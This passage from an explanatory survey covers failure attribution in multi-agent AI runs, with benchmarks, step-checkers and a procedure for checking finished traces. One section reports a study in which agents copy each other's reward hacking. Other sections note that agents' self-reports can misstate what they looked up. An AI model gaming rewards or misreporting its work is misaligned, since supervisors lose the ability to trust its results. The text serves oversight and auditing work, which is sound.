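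Some published scores are much higher, but they come from artificial errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by how likely each was to be the decisive one. The program found the exact step in 90.9% of runs on Who&When Pro and 27.1% on TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures. Who&When Pro consists of successful runs that were made to fail by inserting an error (*ReCast*, 2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in that benchmark that can reveal the answer.

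RecordRoute's own tests support this. It still found the faulty step in 87% of the Who&When Pro runs after the researchers hid the words that carried the content. On agent systems it had not seen in training, it was right 49% of the time, no better than always choosing the last step. High scores on single-agent runs deserve similar caution because those runs come from the same benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves them out of its tests because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum.

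People do not always agree on the decisive step. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each failed run. Their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120 steps. The runs also differed in subject matter, so length may not be the only reason for the gap.

### Automated checks that narrow what a person reads

A program that cannot reliably name the faulty step can still shorten the search. On CatchBench, another set of natural failures, RecordRoute ranked the faulty step first in 37% of runs and among its top three in 78%. These runs had only about nine steps on average, so three random steps would include the fault 35% of the time. A standard text search reached 66%. A person can read three steps quickly, but finding nothing wrong in them doesn't mean the run had no fault, because in more than a fifth of the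 runs the fault would be in another step.

Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *VeriLA*, apply a similar idea to plan graphs. Each type of agent has a written role and an expected output format. After a run, a separate checker for each agent predicts whether its output is faulty and flags it for the user. The prediction combines three kinds of evidence:

- another model's scores against criteria that people wrote for that agent
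- signs of uncertainty, such as different answers when the agent repeats the step
- the type of step and its position in the plan

In one example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The agent that should have subtracted 3 from 16 returned 5 instead of 13, and the next two agents returned nothing. Someone checking from the last step backwards would first see a multiplication with no result, but the step that needs fixing is the first subtraction.

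With GPT-4o as the model, the checkers were right about 88% of the time on average across four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. Accuracy is probably overstated for the school arithmetic questions, because three crowdworkers labelled 1,975 steps and Sung and colleagues kept only the 973 on which all three agreed, which removed the doubtful cases. Accuracy also depends on how many outputs are faulty. If 12% were faulty, a checker that passed everything would be right 88% of the time and catch no errors.

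VeriLA also combines the scores of all steps in a task to rank tasks by their risk of failure, so a person with limited time can start with the riskiest. No way of combining the scores was best on every set of questions, but a simple average performed consistently. Sung and colleagues had not yet tested the system with users, so its effect on people's effort is unknown.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

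Agents can copy each other's misconduct, so a failure may not have the single source that failure attribution usually looks for. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without properly doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to stop agents from copying it, and the habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

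After finding one faked result, it therefore makes sense for a supervisor to check the agents that could see it before sampling the rest at random. Correcting only the agent that faked it is not enough, because the others may already have started cheating too. It may be safer to rerun those agents from a point before they saw the faked result.

A plan graph can limit what agents see of each other's work, if each agent receives only the inputs it needs. That might slow the spread of cheating, but a faked result could still reach later steps as an ordinary input.

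### A procedure for checking a finished run

The procedure below draws on these findings, although none of the studies tested it as a whole.

1. **Write down the requirements before opening the trace.** List what a correct answer must satisfy, including how to read any ambiguous word in the question. A person who reads the trace first may end up judging the answer by whether the agent's route looks sensible.
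2. **Find evidence for each requirement in the log.** Use the tool's result, not the agent's description of it. Mark the requirement as supported, contradicted or without evidence. For an action outside the system, look at what actually changed.
3. **Check the steps on which the answer depends.** Follow the arrows back from the final answer, and start with the results that would change it most if they were wrong. Confirm at least one of them from a source that the agents did not choose.

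The table compares a sound run of the birthplace plan with one in which the search agent read the wrong row in the list of winners.

| Requirement | Evidence to find | Sound run | Run with the wrong row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner for the 1994–95 season | A search result that gives the name and the season together | Anthony Mason, 1994–95 | Toni Kukoč, 1995–96 (contradicted) |
| Winner for the 2022–23 season | The same | Malcolm Brogdon, 2022–23 | Malcolm Brogdon, 2022–23 |
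| Birthplace of each winner | A search result about that player | Miami and Atlanta | Split and Atlanta |
| Coordinates of both cities | A search result for each city, with the same numbers in the program | Present | Present |
| Distance over the earth's surface in kilometres | The program and its output | About 975 km | About 8,300 km |

Only the first row shows the error directly. In the faulty run, the agents looked up the correct birthplace for Kukoč, coordinates for Split and distance to Atlanta. If they reported that they had identified both winners, found their birthplaces and calculated the distance, that self-report would sound equally convincing for either run. The supervisor catches the mistake because they wrote down the season beforehand and then looked for it in the search result.

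All seven steps feed into the answer, so following the arrows back does not shorten this check. However, errors in some steps can change the answer far more than errors in others. A latitude that is off by 0.01 degrees moves a city by about a kilometre, while the wrong player changed the answer by more than 7,000 km. The supervisor should therefore check the two winners first, then the birthplaces, and finally the coordinates and the program.

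Searching once outside the trace for the list of winners is also worthwhile, because a trace has no entry for a page that no agent opened. In most of the failed recipe runs, for instance, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizers section, even though its heading was visible.

The faulty step is easier to identify than the responsible agent. The search agent returned the wrong name, but the planner had asked for the winner "in the first year" without naming a season, so careful reviewers could disagree about which agent to blame. Either way, the user fixes the error by rewording step 1 to specify the 1994–95 season, then rerunning steps 1, 3, 5 and 7.

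The procedure also reveals a missing lookup when the final answer is correct. If step 6 is missing and the code agent supplies Atlanta's coordinates itself, the self-report may list lookups for both cities, but the log contains a search for only one. The supervisor therefore marks Atlanta's coordinates as lacking evidence and looks them up.
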